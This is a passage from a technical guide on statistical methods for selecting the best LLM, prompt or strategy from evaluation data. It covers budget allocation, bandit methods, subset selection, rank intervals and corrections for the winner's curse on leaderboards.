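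Optimal computing budget allocation, which Chun-Hung Chen developed in the 1990s, divides a fixed budget more finely. If the candidates' samples are independent, the chance that a rival overtakes the best candidate depends on the rival's gap Δ, its variance σ² and its number of samples. The method makes these chances fall at the same rate for all rivals by giving each one samples in proportion to σ²/Δ². The best candidate gets more than any single rival because every comparison involves it. If the gaps in the running example were the true ones and the variances were equal, A would get 1,688 of 4,000 answers, B 1,622, C 405, D 228 and E 57. In practice, the team has to estimate the gaps from a first batch and update the estimates as it collects more answers. A good strategy that starts badly may then get too few samples to recover, and the method does not limit the chance of this.

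### Savings on language model benchmarks

Comparing language models can be expensive enough to make these methods attractive. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, mention a comparison of nine models on nine agent benchmarks that cost about $40,000. Their own method, PULSE, builds on a bandit algorithm called UCB-E, which always tests the model with the highest value of

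observed accuracy + √(a/number of answers)

where a controls how much the algorithm explores. With a = 1, a model at 60% after 25 answers gets 0.80 and one at 64% after 100 answers gets 0.74, so the algorithm tests the first model next.

PULSE also predicts each model's score on questions the model hasn't answered, using patterns in how other models did on them. These predictions can be wrong, so PULSE corrects them with real answers. Suppose a model's predicted accuracy on its unanswered questions is 70% but its true accuracy is 60%. On randomly chosen questions, the predictions are too high by 10 points on average, so subtracting the measured error brings the estimate back to 60% on average. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the real scores, weighting them optimally reduces the estimate's variance by at least 36%.

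Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on recorded scores for 2,200 models on two collections of questions, repeating each experiment 500 times. To find the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E. A version that used the predictions without correcting them did worse than using no predictions.

PULSE also has a proven lower limit on its probability of success, but this limit has little practical value because it depends on the true gaps between models, which the user doesn't know. With 1,000 models and the budget in these experiments, the limit is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The 46% saving was therefore observed in the experiments and is not guaranteed. A user who runs PULSE once cannot tell when the probability of a correct choice has reached 95%.

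Lyu and colleagues (2026) adapted successive rejects to language models in a method called synchronized successive rejects (SySRs). The method exploits similarities between the models' responses, according to *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026). This seems a sensible improvement, because such similarities make paired comparisons precise. But the user still sets the budget in advance and has no fixed error probability.

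*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents Select-LLM, a method for reducing the number of reference answers people must write. Every model still answers every question. The method then requests a reference answer for the question on which the leading models disagree most, updates its estimate of which model is best, and repeats. When two models give the same answer, grading it cannot change the gap between them, so a team can leave many questions ungraded.

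Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets with 156 models, drawing 1,000 random sets of questions from each dataset. It needed fewer reference answers than the strongest alternative on every dataset, by up to 81.8%. This saving is also an average over experiments in which the researchers already knew the best model. Select-LLM has no rule for when to stop. The questions it picks are deliberately unrepresentative, so the winner's average score on them is a poor estimate of its accuracy.

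Xie and colleagues' own method, GittinsEval, takes the economic approach. It gives each combination of model, prompt and settings a Gittins index, which is higher if the combination looks promising, is still uncertain or is cheap to test. The evaluator repeatedly tests the combination with the highest index on another batch of questions, and stops when the combination with the highest index has already answered every question. If the evaluator has to stop sooner, they choose the combination with the highest estimated accuracy after subtracting one standard deviation for uncertainty.

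On four benchmarks, the expected loss was often close to zero at 1% to 2% of the cost of a full evaluation, and the stopping rule typically ended testing at 1% to 10%. Xie and colleagues show that the index gives the best possible trade-off between cost and accuracy, but only if scores follow their normal model and the evaluator may recommend only fully tested combinations. The proof does not limit the probability of a wrong choice. It also treats the combinations as independent, which ignores the benefit of pairing.

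### Evidence that stays valid at every look

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, and the probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%, so the evaluator can check the results after every item and stop for any reason. Statisticians call such a method anytime-valid.

One way to build a test that allows early stopping is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets a fixed fraction of it that A will outscore B on the next item. With a 25% stake, the money grows by a quarter if only A is right, shrinks by a quarter if only B is right, and stays the same after a tie. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can declare A better as soon as the money reaches $20, with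 an error rate of at most 5%. Statisticians call the gambler's running total an e-process.

In the earlier McNemar's test example, A alone was right on 20 of 200 items and B alone on 12. The gambler would have 1.25²⁰ × 0.75¹², or about $2.75. If A kept winning at the same rate, the gambler would reach $20 after about 593 items, while an ordinary one-sided test that the team ran only once would become significant at 271. The 25% stake is the best one for this example, but nobody would know that beforehand. Khosravi and Huo spread the money equally over five stakes from 3% to 50%, which would take about 840 items to reach $20 here.

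This comparison overstates how many extra items the option to stop early requires, because a team that plans a single test has to allow for bad luck. That test would need about 612 items for an 80% chance of a significant result. A betting test with the best stake would need about the same number on average, but the number would vary widely.

To rank many models, Khosravi and Huo run a separate gambler for each ordered pair and rule out any ranking that contradicts too much of the evidence. They then report only what all the remaining rankings have in common. For 395 models, their fast version may require a gambler to turn $1 into about $3.1 million. Because the money grows exponentially, this takes only about five times as many items as reaching $20.

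They tested the method on recorded results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, taking the questions in 50 random orders and checking the rankings after every 1% of each benchmark. The table shows what share of the true differences between pairs of models the method had established halfway through each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | All 395 models | Twenty highest-scoring models |
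|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 86% | 50% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 77% | 49% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 78% | 22% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 26% | 2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 48% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 55% | 17% |

None of these runs contained a false statement. The evaluator can also stop testing a model once it is clear whether that model belongs in the top three. On MMLU, this rule classified all 395 models using 6.2% of the full evaluation. On the other benchmarks it used 15% to 47%, and on four of them a few models near third place remained undecided. Most of the saving comes from models far below the top three. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, the rule used 31% of the MMLU evaluation.

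Allowing early looks makes differences harder to establish here too. With a single planned look after a quarter of the questions, fixed-sample methods established up to 8 percentage points more of the differences among the top twenty models than Khosravi and Huo's method did. After half the questions, Khosravi and Huo's method did at least as well as the strongest fixed-sample method on five of the six benchmarks. Part of this improvement comes from treating the benchmark's questions as the whole population, so that uncertainty disappears as the questions run out. A team that wants to know how the models would rank on new questions can use another version of the method, which lacks that benefit.

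*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, mainly at Google Research, November 2026) used the same kind of bet for evaluations in which people choose the better of two answers. Its method ranks models with a sorting algorithm that decides which pair to compare next. For each pair, a language model predicts which prompts are likely to produce a clear preference, and the method uses those prompts more often. It then reweights the evidence so that the result still applies to the original mix of prompts.

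The method ranked models with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. If two models differ, the chance of naming the wrong one as better is at most α, even if the predictions about prompts are poor. This limit applies to each comparison, not to the whole ranking. Sorting ten models takes about 25 comparisons, so with α at 5% for each, the final order could easily contain a mistake. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues vary α between comparisons to balance accuracy against the amount of evaluation needed.

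### When a fixed sample is better

Hong and colleagues explain that early selection methods tested everything in batches because crop and drug trials took so long. Sequential methods became popular in the 1990s, when computers could produce one simulated result after another. Language models can answer thousands of questions in parallel, so batches regain some of their advantage. In the Kim–Nelson example, checking after every item from 50 to 160 would mean more than 100 rounds of waiting. Checking every 25 items would take six rounds and 2,600 answers. At 10 cents an answer, that saves $82 compared with testing all five strategies on 171 items at once, which may not be worth the delay or extra programming.

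A fixed sample also suits a team that needs to know more than which strategy is best. An adaptive method tends to drop a strategy just after a run of bad luck, so the dropped strategy's average is too low. It also leaves some scores missing, so the team can't use them to check for specialist strategies or study why a strategy fails. If the team will publish one comparison on a planned date, a fixed design gives it the simplest analysis and often the most statistical power.

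Uneven sampling is most useful when there are dozens or hundreds of candidates, most of them clearly worse than the best, and each answer is expensive. It helps much less when the candidates are close in performance. Khosravi and Huo found that dropping models early saved almost nothing among the top twenty models on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande.

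## Reporting a set of candidates when no single winner can be named

A team may run out of items or money while the leading candidates are still close. In the running example, A leads B by 1.5 points after 200 items with four samples per cell, which is less than one standard error. The team can report a set of strategies that probably includes the best one, instead of naming A the winner. Shanti Gupta introduced this approach, called subset selection, in 1956.

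### Gupta's rule

Gupta's rule keeps every candidate whose observed score is within a certain distance of the top score. When the candidates share items, the distance is

distance = h × √(V/N)

Here h and V have the same meaning as in Bechhofer's formula, so the distance in the running example is 2.16 × 2.0, or 4.3 points. B, C and D trail A by 1.5, 3.0 and 4.0 points, so they stay in the set with A. E trails by 8.0 points and drops out. The team can say with 95% confidence that the best of the five strategies is A, B, C or D.

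D stays in the set of candidates even though a separate test of A against D gave a p-value of 0.046. A leads D by 2.0 standard errors, which exceeds the threshold of 1.96 for a single pair but not the threshold of 2.16, which accounts for chance variation among four rivals.

Goldsman and colleagues give a short proof that the set contains the best candidate with probability at least 1−α:

1. The rule drops the best candidate only if some rival scores more than h standard errors above it.
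2. No rival is truly better, so a rival can get that far ahead only with more than h standard errors of luck.
3. By the definition of h, the probability that none of the M−1 rivals is that lucky is 1−α.

The proof does not involve the number of items, because a smaller test has a larger standard error and so a wider distance. It does not involve δ either. Milton and Rizvi (1989) explain in *On Computation of Integrals for Selection from Multivariate Normal Populations* that Gupta's guarantee holds whatever the true scores are, while Bechhofer's applies only if the best candidate leads by at least δ. But the team still has to fix the number of items in advance, because recalculating the set after every batch and stopping when it looks small enough raises the error rate, as repeated significance tests do.

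In return, the user cannot control the size of the set. Goldsman and colleagues note that no procedure can guarantee a set of one at every sample size. If all five strategies were equally accurate, each would stay in the set 95% of the time, so the set would contain 4.75 strategies on average, however many items the team used.

When the candidates do differ, more items shrink the set. If the observed scores in the running example stayed the same, the results would be:

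| Items | Distance, in points | Strategies in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.6 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 100 | 6.1 | A, B, C, D |
| 200 | 4.3 | A, B, C, D |
| 250 | 3.9 | A, B, C |
| 500 | 2.7 | A, B |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | A, B |
| 1,700 | 1.5 | A |

Real scores would change as items were added. If A's true lead over B is 1.5 points, testing on 1,700 items would remove B only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,200 items. Adding samples per item helps less. With the original 200 items, the distance would still be 2.6 points even with unlimited samples, so B would stay.

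A team that can accept a small loss of accuracy, δ, can subtract it from the distance, as Goldsman and colleagues do in the screening step of a longer procedure. With δ at 2 points, the distance falls from 4.3 to 2.3 points and only A and B remain. The set then has a 95% probability of containing a strategy within 2 points of the best, though perhaps not the best itself. If δ is 4.3 points or more, only the top scorer remains, as in Bechhofer's rule.

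Another version of the problem is for users who want the candidate most likely to win a contest. According to *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025), Gupta and Nagel published the first major method for it in 1967, but the calculation is practical only for small numbers of candidates and contests.

### Multiple comparisons with the best

Gupta's set gives no indication of how far behind each member might be. A related method, multiple comparisons with the best (MCB), gives an interval for the gap between each candidate and the best of its rivals. The statistician Jason Hsu developed it in the 1980s. The evaluator subtracts the highest rival's observed score from the candidate's own and calculates

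lower limit = observed gap − distance, or zero if this is positive

upper limit = observed gap + distance, or zero if this is negative

The distance is the same as in Gupta's rule, 4.3 points in the running example:

| Strategy | Observed gap to the best rival, in points | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | −2.8 to 5.8 |
| B | −1.5 | −5.8 to 2.8 |
| C | −3.0 | −7.3 to 1.3 |
| D | −4.0 | −8.3 to 0.3 |
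| E | −8.0 | −12.3 to 0 |

The probability that all five intervals are correct is at least 95%. An interval can be wrong only if chance raises some rival's measured score, relative to the best candidate's, by more than h standard errors. Gupta's rule can fail only in the same case.

Gupta's set consists of exactly the strategies whose upper limit is above zero, which are the ones that could still be the best. The lower limits connect the intervals to Bechhofer's rule. If the team chooses N so that the distance is at most δ, the top scorer's lower limit is at least −δ, which is the guarantee of a good selection. A team using either rule can therefore report these intervals without collecting more data.

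The interval for E shows that E is not the best strategy, but it doesn't give the minimum gap between E and the best. To find that minimum, the team would need intervals for the differences between all ten pairs of strategies, which extend 2.73 standard errors on each side instead of 2.16. Those intervals would show that E is at least 2.5 points behind A.

### When some pairs are noisier than others

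The calculations so far use the same variance for the difference between every pair of strategies. Suppose D is a rewording of A, so the two usually succeed on the same items, and the variance of their difference is 0.04 rather than 0.08. The standard error of the difference is then 1.4 points, so A's 4-point lead is 2.8 standard errors, which is enough to remove D from the set.

A paired bootstrap handles unequal variances and correlations without a formula for either. One version works like this:

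1. Average each strategy's four answers to each item, which gives a table with 200 rows and five columns.
2. Draw 200 rows at random with replacement. Each row keeps all five scores, so items that are hard for several strategies remain hard for all of them.
3. Treat one strategy as the possible best. For each rival, calculate how much its lead in the new table exceeds its lead in the original, and divide by the standard error for that pair. Record the largest of the four results.
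4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The value that 95% of the recorded results stay below replaces h for this strategy.
5. Keep the strategy unless some rival's observed lead over it is larger than this value times the standard error for that pair.
6. Do the same for the other four strategies.

If the items come from shared templates, the evaluator should resample whole templates instead of single items. The method also needs a reasonable number of items, because resampling cannot reveal kinds of item that a small test missed.

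*The Leaderboard Lottery* (ICML 2026) tested how often a leaderboard's top model is really the best by resampling the prompts in data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. The reported winner was the true best between 0% and 58% of the time. The paper proposes instead reporting a set of plausible winners, using paired-bootstrap multiple comparisons with the best (MCB). The 95% sets contained 8 to 35 models, and they included the best model at least 95% of the time in synthetic data and on six calibrated leaderboard tasks. Top ranks were similarly unstable in a simulation of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers.

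These results show that ranking first is weak evidence that a model is the best, but they don't show that users lose much accuracy by choosing it. If ten models are within half a point of each other, the reported winner will usually not be the best, but its accuracy will be at most half a point lower. To judge how much accuracy they could lose, users need the intervals from multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) as well as the candidate set.

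Sometimes a candidate set is too large to be useful. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models and found the top 50 statistically indistinguishable. Nearly two-thirds of the decisive votes canceled each other out. If voters with different needs prefer different models, more votes may not produce a clear overall winner, and comparing the models separately for each kind of task would be more useful.

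### Rank intervals

Readers of a leaderboard often want to know more than which models might be first. A rank interval gives the range of positions a model could hold, and the evaluator can build it from paired tests. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe the method. With rank 1 as the best of M candidates,

best possible rank = 1 + number of candidates shown to be better

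worst possible rank = M − number of candidates shown to be worse

The five strategies need 20 one-sided tests, because each could be better than each of the other four. To keep the chance of any false result below 5%, the team can use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. A is better than E with a p-value of 0.00003, and B is better than E with 0.0006. The next smallest, for C over E, is 0.0062, which is above its limit of 0.0028. Only two differences are therefore established, and the rank intervals are:

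| Strategy | Observed rank | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| D | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| E | 5 | 3 to 5 |

These intervals are simultaneous, meaning that all five contain the true ranks with probability at least 95%. A marginal interval has the same probability of containing the true rank of one strategy considered alone, and it is often narrower. If the team had decided before the test to ask only about E, it would have had to correct only for the tests involving E, and it could have said with 95% confidence that E is last. It could not say this if it picked E after seeing that E had the lowest score. Simultaneous intervals are safer for a published leaderboard, because readers see the whole list before picking which strategies to focus on.

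Rank intervals can separate models whose ordinary error bars overlap. A's 95% interval runs from 58.5% to 69.5%. If E's score has the same standard error, its interval runs from 50.5% to 61.5%. These intervals overlap by 3 points, but A's lead over E is four standard errors in a paired test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which compares systems that identify a word's meaning in a sentence, also warns that models with overlapping error bars can still differ, and uses paired tests for close comparisons.

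Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) explain in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* that ranks depend on differences between models, so a separate interval for each model's score is generally the wrong starting point. Ranks derived from separate intervals can overstate or understate the uncertainty, depending on the true scores. Intervals for the differences avoid this problem and can leave two models unranked relative to each other when the data don't separate them.

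The width of a rank interval also depends on what the evaluator treats as a random sample. Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed 15 models on 57 subjects from MMLU, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, the test distinguished every model from the others. When they treated the subjects as the sample, several intervals overlapped, and three different models could have ranked fourth. The wider intervals suit claims about new subjects, for which 570,000 answers per model provide only 57 independent observations.

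A simpler way to get rank intervals is to bootstrap the items, rank the models in each resample, and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. This is unreliable when models are nearly tied. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports simulations with some tied models, in which bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on paired tests. The bootstrap does badly here because it resamples the observed scores, which include any chance difference between the tied models. If A and B were equally accurate, there would still be a one in ten chance that the model with the higher observed score would lead in more than 95% of resamples.

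*What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports score differences and rank intervals for 32 systems that continue children's stories with a picture, narration and speech. The leading system scored 7.749 out of 10 and the runner-up 7.730. The leader was ahead in 89% of 20,000 resamples, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.011 to 0.050. Hyeon and colleagues do not call this a firm ordering, and they note that 89% is not the probability that the leader is better. They label the rank intervals as marginal, meaning that each covers one system's rank and not the whole ranking at once. The intervals come from the ranks in the resamples, so the leader's interval of 1 to 2 may be too narrow.

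After Holm's correction, Hyeon and colleagues found significant differences between 462 of the 496 pairs of systems, but only 8 of the 31 pairs next to each other in the ranking. A leaderboard can therefore distinguish strong systems from weak ones and still leave the order of most neighbors uncertain. Xu and colleagues propose a format called RULER, which reports rank intervals and adjusted scores together.

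### Why members of a set are not necessarily equal

In the running example, A, B, C and D could each be the best, but the data don't show that they are equally good. D may be the best strategy, but its MCB interval also allows it to be 8.3 points behind. With only 50 items, all five strategies would be in the set because the test would be too small to exclude any of them.

Another mistake is to group strategies into a tier because no adjacent pair differs significantly. After Holm's correction, the team cannot separate A from B, B from C, C from D, or D from E. Chaining these pairs would put all five strategies in one tier, although A leads E by four standard errors. Hyeon and colleagues refuse to build tiers this way because differences too small for the test to detect can add up to a detectable one.

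Khosravi and Huo build tiers only from established differences. A model goes in the second tier if at least one other model has been shown to be better, in the third if there is a chain of two such results above it, and so on. This rule would put A, B, C and D in the first tier and E in the second. But Khosravi and Huo warn that a model in a higher tier is not necessarily better than every model below it. Here the team has shown that A and B are better than E, but not that C or D is. E's place in the second tier means only that its true rank is 2 or worse.

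### What an equivalence claim needs

For a single pair, an equivalence claim needs a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −δ and δ. For a set, the lower MCB limits show how far each member could be behind the best. In the running example, A could be up to 2.8 points behind, B 5.8, C 7.3 and D 8.3. With δ at 5 points, the team can claim that A is close enough to the best strategy, but not that the other three are.

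If the observed gaps stayed the same, the team would need 305 items to show that B is within 5 points of the best, 934 for C and 3,733 for D. D needs so many because its observed gap of 4 points is close to the 5-point limit.

Neuhof and Benjamini use a margin for a different purpose. In one analysis, they count a model as better only if the test shows that it leads by more than 2 points, so that trivial differences on a large benchmark don't produce separate ranks. With the same margin in the running example, only A's lead over E would pass the test after Holm's correction. Failing the test doesn't show that two models are equivalent. A's lead over D, for example, could be much larger than 2 points, but 200 items are too few to show it.

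### Choosing within the set

A team usually has to pick one strategy, and accuracy is rarely its only concern. Goldsman and colleagues suggest using MCB intervals when a design that scores slightly lower is easier to install or cheaper to maintain, since the intervals show how much performance the user might give up by choosing it.

Suppose B costs 0.6 cents less per item than the other four strategies because its answers are shorter, and a right answer is again worth 10 cents more than a wrong one. The saving is worth 6 points of accuracy. B is at most 5.8 points behind the best strategy, so the team can choose it with 95% confidence that it will not lose money. If the saving were only 0.3 cents, worth 3 points, B would still look like the better choice because its observed accuracy is only 1.5 points behind, but the team could no longer rule out a loss of up to 0.28 cents per item.

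The team can make this comparison for every strategy and choose afterward, because the five intervals are correct together. It shouldn't just take the cheapest member of the set. With 50 items the set would include E, so a team following that rule might choose E however poor it was. A strategy outside the set can also be the right choice. With the original 200 items, E could be as much as 12.3 points behind, but a saving of 1.3 cents per item would cover even that.

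The team also needs to value speed and simplicity in points of accuracy. Before seeing the scores, it might decide that answering in two seconds instead of twenty is worth 3 points, or that a prompt its staff can easily maintain is worth 1 point. It can then compare these values with the observed gaps and the lower limits, as it would with money.

If the possible loss is still too large, the team can collect more data on A, B, C and D and leave out E. Goldsman and colleagues describe a combined procedure in which the user divides the permitted error equally between screening and the final choice. For an overall guarantee of 95%, each stage must be correct with probability 97.5%, which makes the first set slightly larger. At 200 items the distance would rise from 4.3 to about 4.9 points, and E would still drop out.

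## Stating the winner's score and writing up the result

A team that adopts Strategy A will want to report the strategy's accuracy. The observed 64.0% is probably too high because of the winner's curse, but the team can estimate the excess and subtract it before writing up the result.

### How far the top score overstates

Suppose all five strategies have the same true accuracy. Each observed score is that accuracy plus a random error with two parts. The first part comes from the difficulty of the shared test items. It is the same for all five strategies, so it doesn't affect which one wins, and it averages zero over many tests. The second part is specific to each strategy.

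The paired variance gives the size of this second part. The difference between two strategies' scores has variance V/N, and the common part cancels out of it. Each strategy's own error therefore contributes half, or V/(2N). With V = 0.08 and N = 200, that is a standard deviation of 1.41 points. The highest of five draws from a normal curve lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner's score is about 1.6 points too high. In general,

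expected overstatement = c × √(V/(2N))

where c is the expected value of the highest of M draws from a standard normal curve. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With four samples per cell, the overstatement in points is:

| Equal candidates (M) | 50 items | 200 items | 800 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
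| 100 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Quadrupling the number of items halves the overstatement. Having 20 times as many candidates roughly doubles it, from 1.6 to 3.5 points at 200 items. Taking more samples also reduces it. For five equal strategies on 200 items, the overstatement is 2.8 points with one sample per cell and 1.0 with unlimited samples. If each strategy had its own set of 200 items, the common part would differ between strategies, and the overstatement at K = 4 would be 3.2 points.

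The winner's score is overstated most, on average, when all five candidates are equally good, because the winner is then the luckiest of them. A candidate that is far ahead wins without needing luck. If the observed accuracies in the running example were the true accuracies, the top score would be about 0.8 points too high on average, half the figure for equal strategies.

Any claimed improvement is overstated in the same way. Suppose the team also tested its old prompt on the 200 items but didn't include it among the candidates. The old prompt's error averages zero, so on average the winner's gain over it is overstated by as much as the winner's score is.

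### Scoring the winner again

The most reliable correction is to test A on new items of the same kind. The new score wasn't used to choose A, so it has no selection bias. With 200 new items and four samples each, the test takes only 800 answers, because the other four strategies don't have to run again. However, someone has to find or write the items, and the new score has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is larger than the bias it removes.

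If no new items are available, the team can draw four new answers from A on each old item. With five equal strategies, this removes the roughly 1.0 of the 1.6 points that came from lucky answers. The other 0.6 points come from items that happened to suit the winner, and they still inflate its score unless the team is making a claim about these 200 items only.

Sample splitting needs no new data. The team chooses a strategy on 100 items and reports its score on the other 100. Both steps are less reliable with half the items. If the best strategy leads every rival by 5 points, the chance of choosing it falls from about 98% with 200 items to 89% with 100, and the standard error of the reported score rises to 3.9 points.

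In a variation, the team still chooses the winner using all 200 items. It also splits the items in half many times, each time picking the winner on one half and measuring how far its score drops on the other. The team averages these drops, multiplies the average by √(1/2) to adjust for the full number of items, and subtracts the result from the overall winner's score on all 200 items.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap falls short

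Resampling can also estimate the overstatement without collecting new answers. The evaluator bootstraps the items, ranks the strategies again in each resample, and records how far the winner's score in that resample exceeds the same strategy's score on the full test. The average excess is the estimated overstatement.

The ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many items as the test contains, underestimates how much the winner's score is overstated when the true scores are equal. As with rank intervals, the resamples come from data that already include the leader's lucky lead, so the leader needs less luck to win again. For two equal candidates with normal errors, the bootstrap estimate averages only 71% of the true overstatement. A larger test doesn't raise this percentage, because the lucky lead and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate.

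The m-out-of-N bootstrap draws m items, fewer than the N in the full test, which makes the resampling noise larger relative to the lucky lead. The evaluator then multiplies the average excess by √(m/N) to return to the scale of the full test. For two equal candidates, the resulting correction averages 1/√(1 + m/N) of the lucky lead, or 79% with 117 draws from 200 items and 95% with 20 draws. But a very small resample also hides real gaps, so the evaluator may subtract too much from a winner that is truly ahead.

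Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, rounded down, which gives 117 for a test of 200 items. In the running example, the ordinary bootstrap would subtract about 0.8 points from A's score. Their version subtracts about 1.0, giving a corrected accuracy of 63.0%.

### RULER on public leaderboards

RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), the reporting format that Xu and colleagues propose, applies this bootstrap to every position on a leaderboard, not only the first. The same resamples give each model a rank interval covering the middle 80% of its ranks. RULER goes down the list and adds models to a tier as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank.

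On the February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two systems tied for first at 79.2%. RULER subtracts 0.9 points from each, leaving 78.3%. Each of the two came first in about 30% of resamples, and the third-placed system came first in 26%. The leading tier contains 13 of the 173 models.

Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It exceeds 1 point on seven of them, and 12 have more than one model in the leading tier. Some of the results are:

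| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjustment, in points | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 0.09 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 0.53 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 3.07 | 5 |
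| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 3.86 | 19 |

The two largest adjustments are on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The adjustment for Tau2 Airline, a set of customer-service scenarios, is nearly six times that for AlpacaEval 2, although Tau2 Airline has only seven models to compare and AlpacaEval 2 has 208. Tau2 Telecom also has few tasks, but its leader is so far ahead that luck hardly matters.

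To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the top model's score across the benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. Errors should be smaller on the full benchmarks, which have twice as many tasks.

These averages describe bias, but a single corrected score can still be well off. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true accuracies were known, the correction cut the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The typical size of the error, including random noise, fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The ordinary bootstrap left 0.46 points of bias. Averaging over repeated splits left 0.06, but its corrections varied more, so its typical error was slightly larger, at 1.64 points compared with 1.55.

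The proof that the correction works assumes exact tiers, meaning that models within a group have identical true scores and clear gaps separate the groups. Real models are rarely identical, and Xu and colleagues call the assumption an idealization. To show what can go wrong, they compare two models on 500 tasks. When the true gap is half a point, the correction reduces the bias from about 1.2 points to 0.2. When the gap is 10 points, the winner's score has almost no bias, but the correction still subtracts about 0.2 points.

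The adjustment and the leading tier also depend on the settings. Before averaging over the two tied leaders, the adjustment for first place on SWE-bench Verified is 1.12 points with the default m and 1.91 with the smallest m in the sensitivity test. The default gave the smallest adjustment on all 14 benchmarks. The leading tier grows from 13 models to 24 if the rank intervals cover 95% of resamples instead of 80%, and shrinks to four in a stress test that moves all tasks from the same code repository together. Unlike Gupta's set, the leading tier doesn't have a guaranteed 95% chance of including the best model.

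In 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers who claim a record to lead by more than the estimated inflation and to check the tiers too. The first condition is weak on its own because, by Wang's rule, the gap between two models scoring near 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a lead of 0.9 points is half a standard error.

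### Tuning is selection too

A developer who rewrites a prompt after studying its failures and tests it again on the same items is adding a candidate to the comparison. Evaluating 20 checkpoints and keeping the best also adds candidates. The data variance between checkpoints from one training run is small, but prediction noise remains. If training had stopped improving the model, the best of 20 checkpoints on 200 items would still score about 2.1 points too high with four samples per item, and about 4.2 with one.

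Testing new prompts one at a time still biases the measured gains upward if the developer keeps a prompt only when it scores higher. Suppose a new prompt is truly 2 points worse than the current one, and the standard error of the gap is 2 points. The new prompt will score higher in about 16% of such tests. In those tests its measured gain averages about 1 point, so the developer records an improvement from a change that lowers the true score by 2 points.

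Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflates the winner's score in automated tuning. In each round, small Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions, and the program kept the top scorer if it beat the current version. Every round used the same selection items, and 600 separate items were used to measure true progress. With 16 selection items, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the separate ones. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

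The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task, so the program was mostly choosing among harmful changes. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a change did not beat keeping the top scorer. Hu and Tang found similar overstatement in two established prompt optimizers. On 16 validation items, GEPA's score was 26 points too high and MIPROv2's was 7 points too high.

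The proposed remedy is to score the starting and final instructions on items not used for selection. With 64 such items, the reported gain was right on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points. A small held-out test set therefore gives an unbiased estimate that may still be too noisy to use.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ask in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* whether the reported score should describe the prompt that happened to win or the whole procedure of tuning with a given budget and then using the result on new data. Their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of prompts after tuning, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of items in two. It uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to score the weighted mix, then averages the scores across splits.

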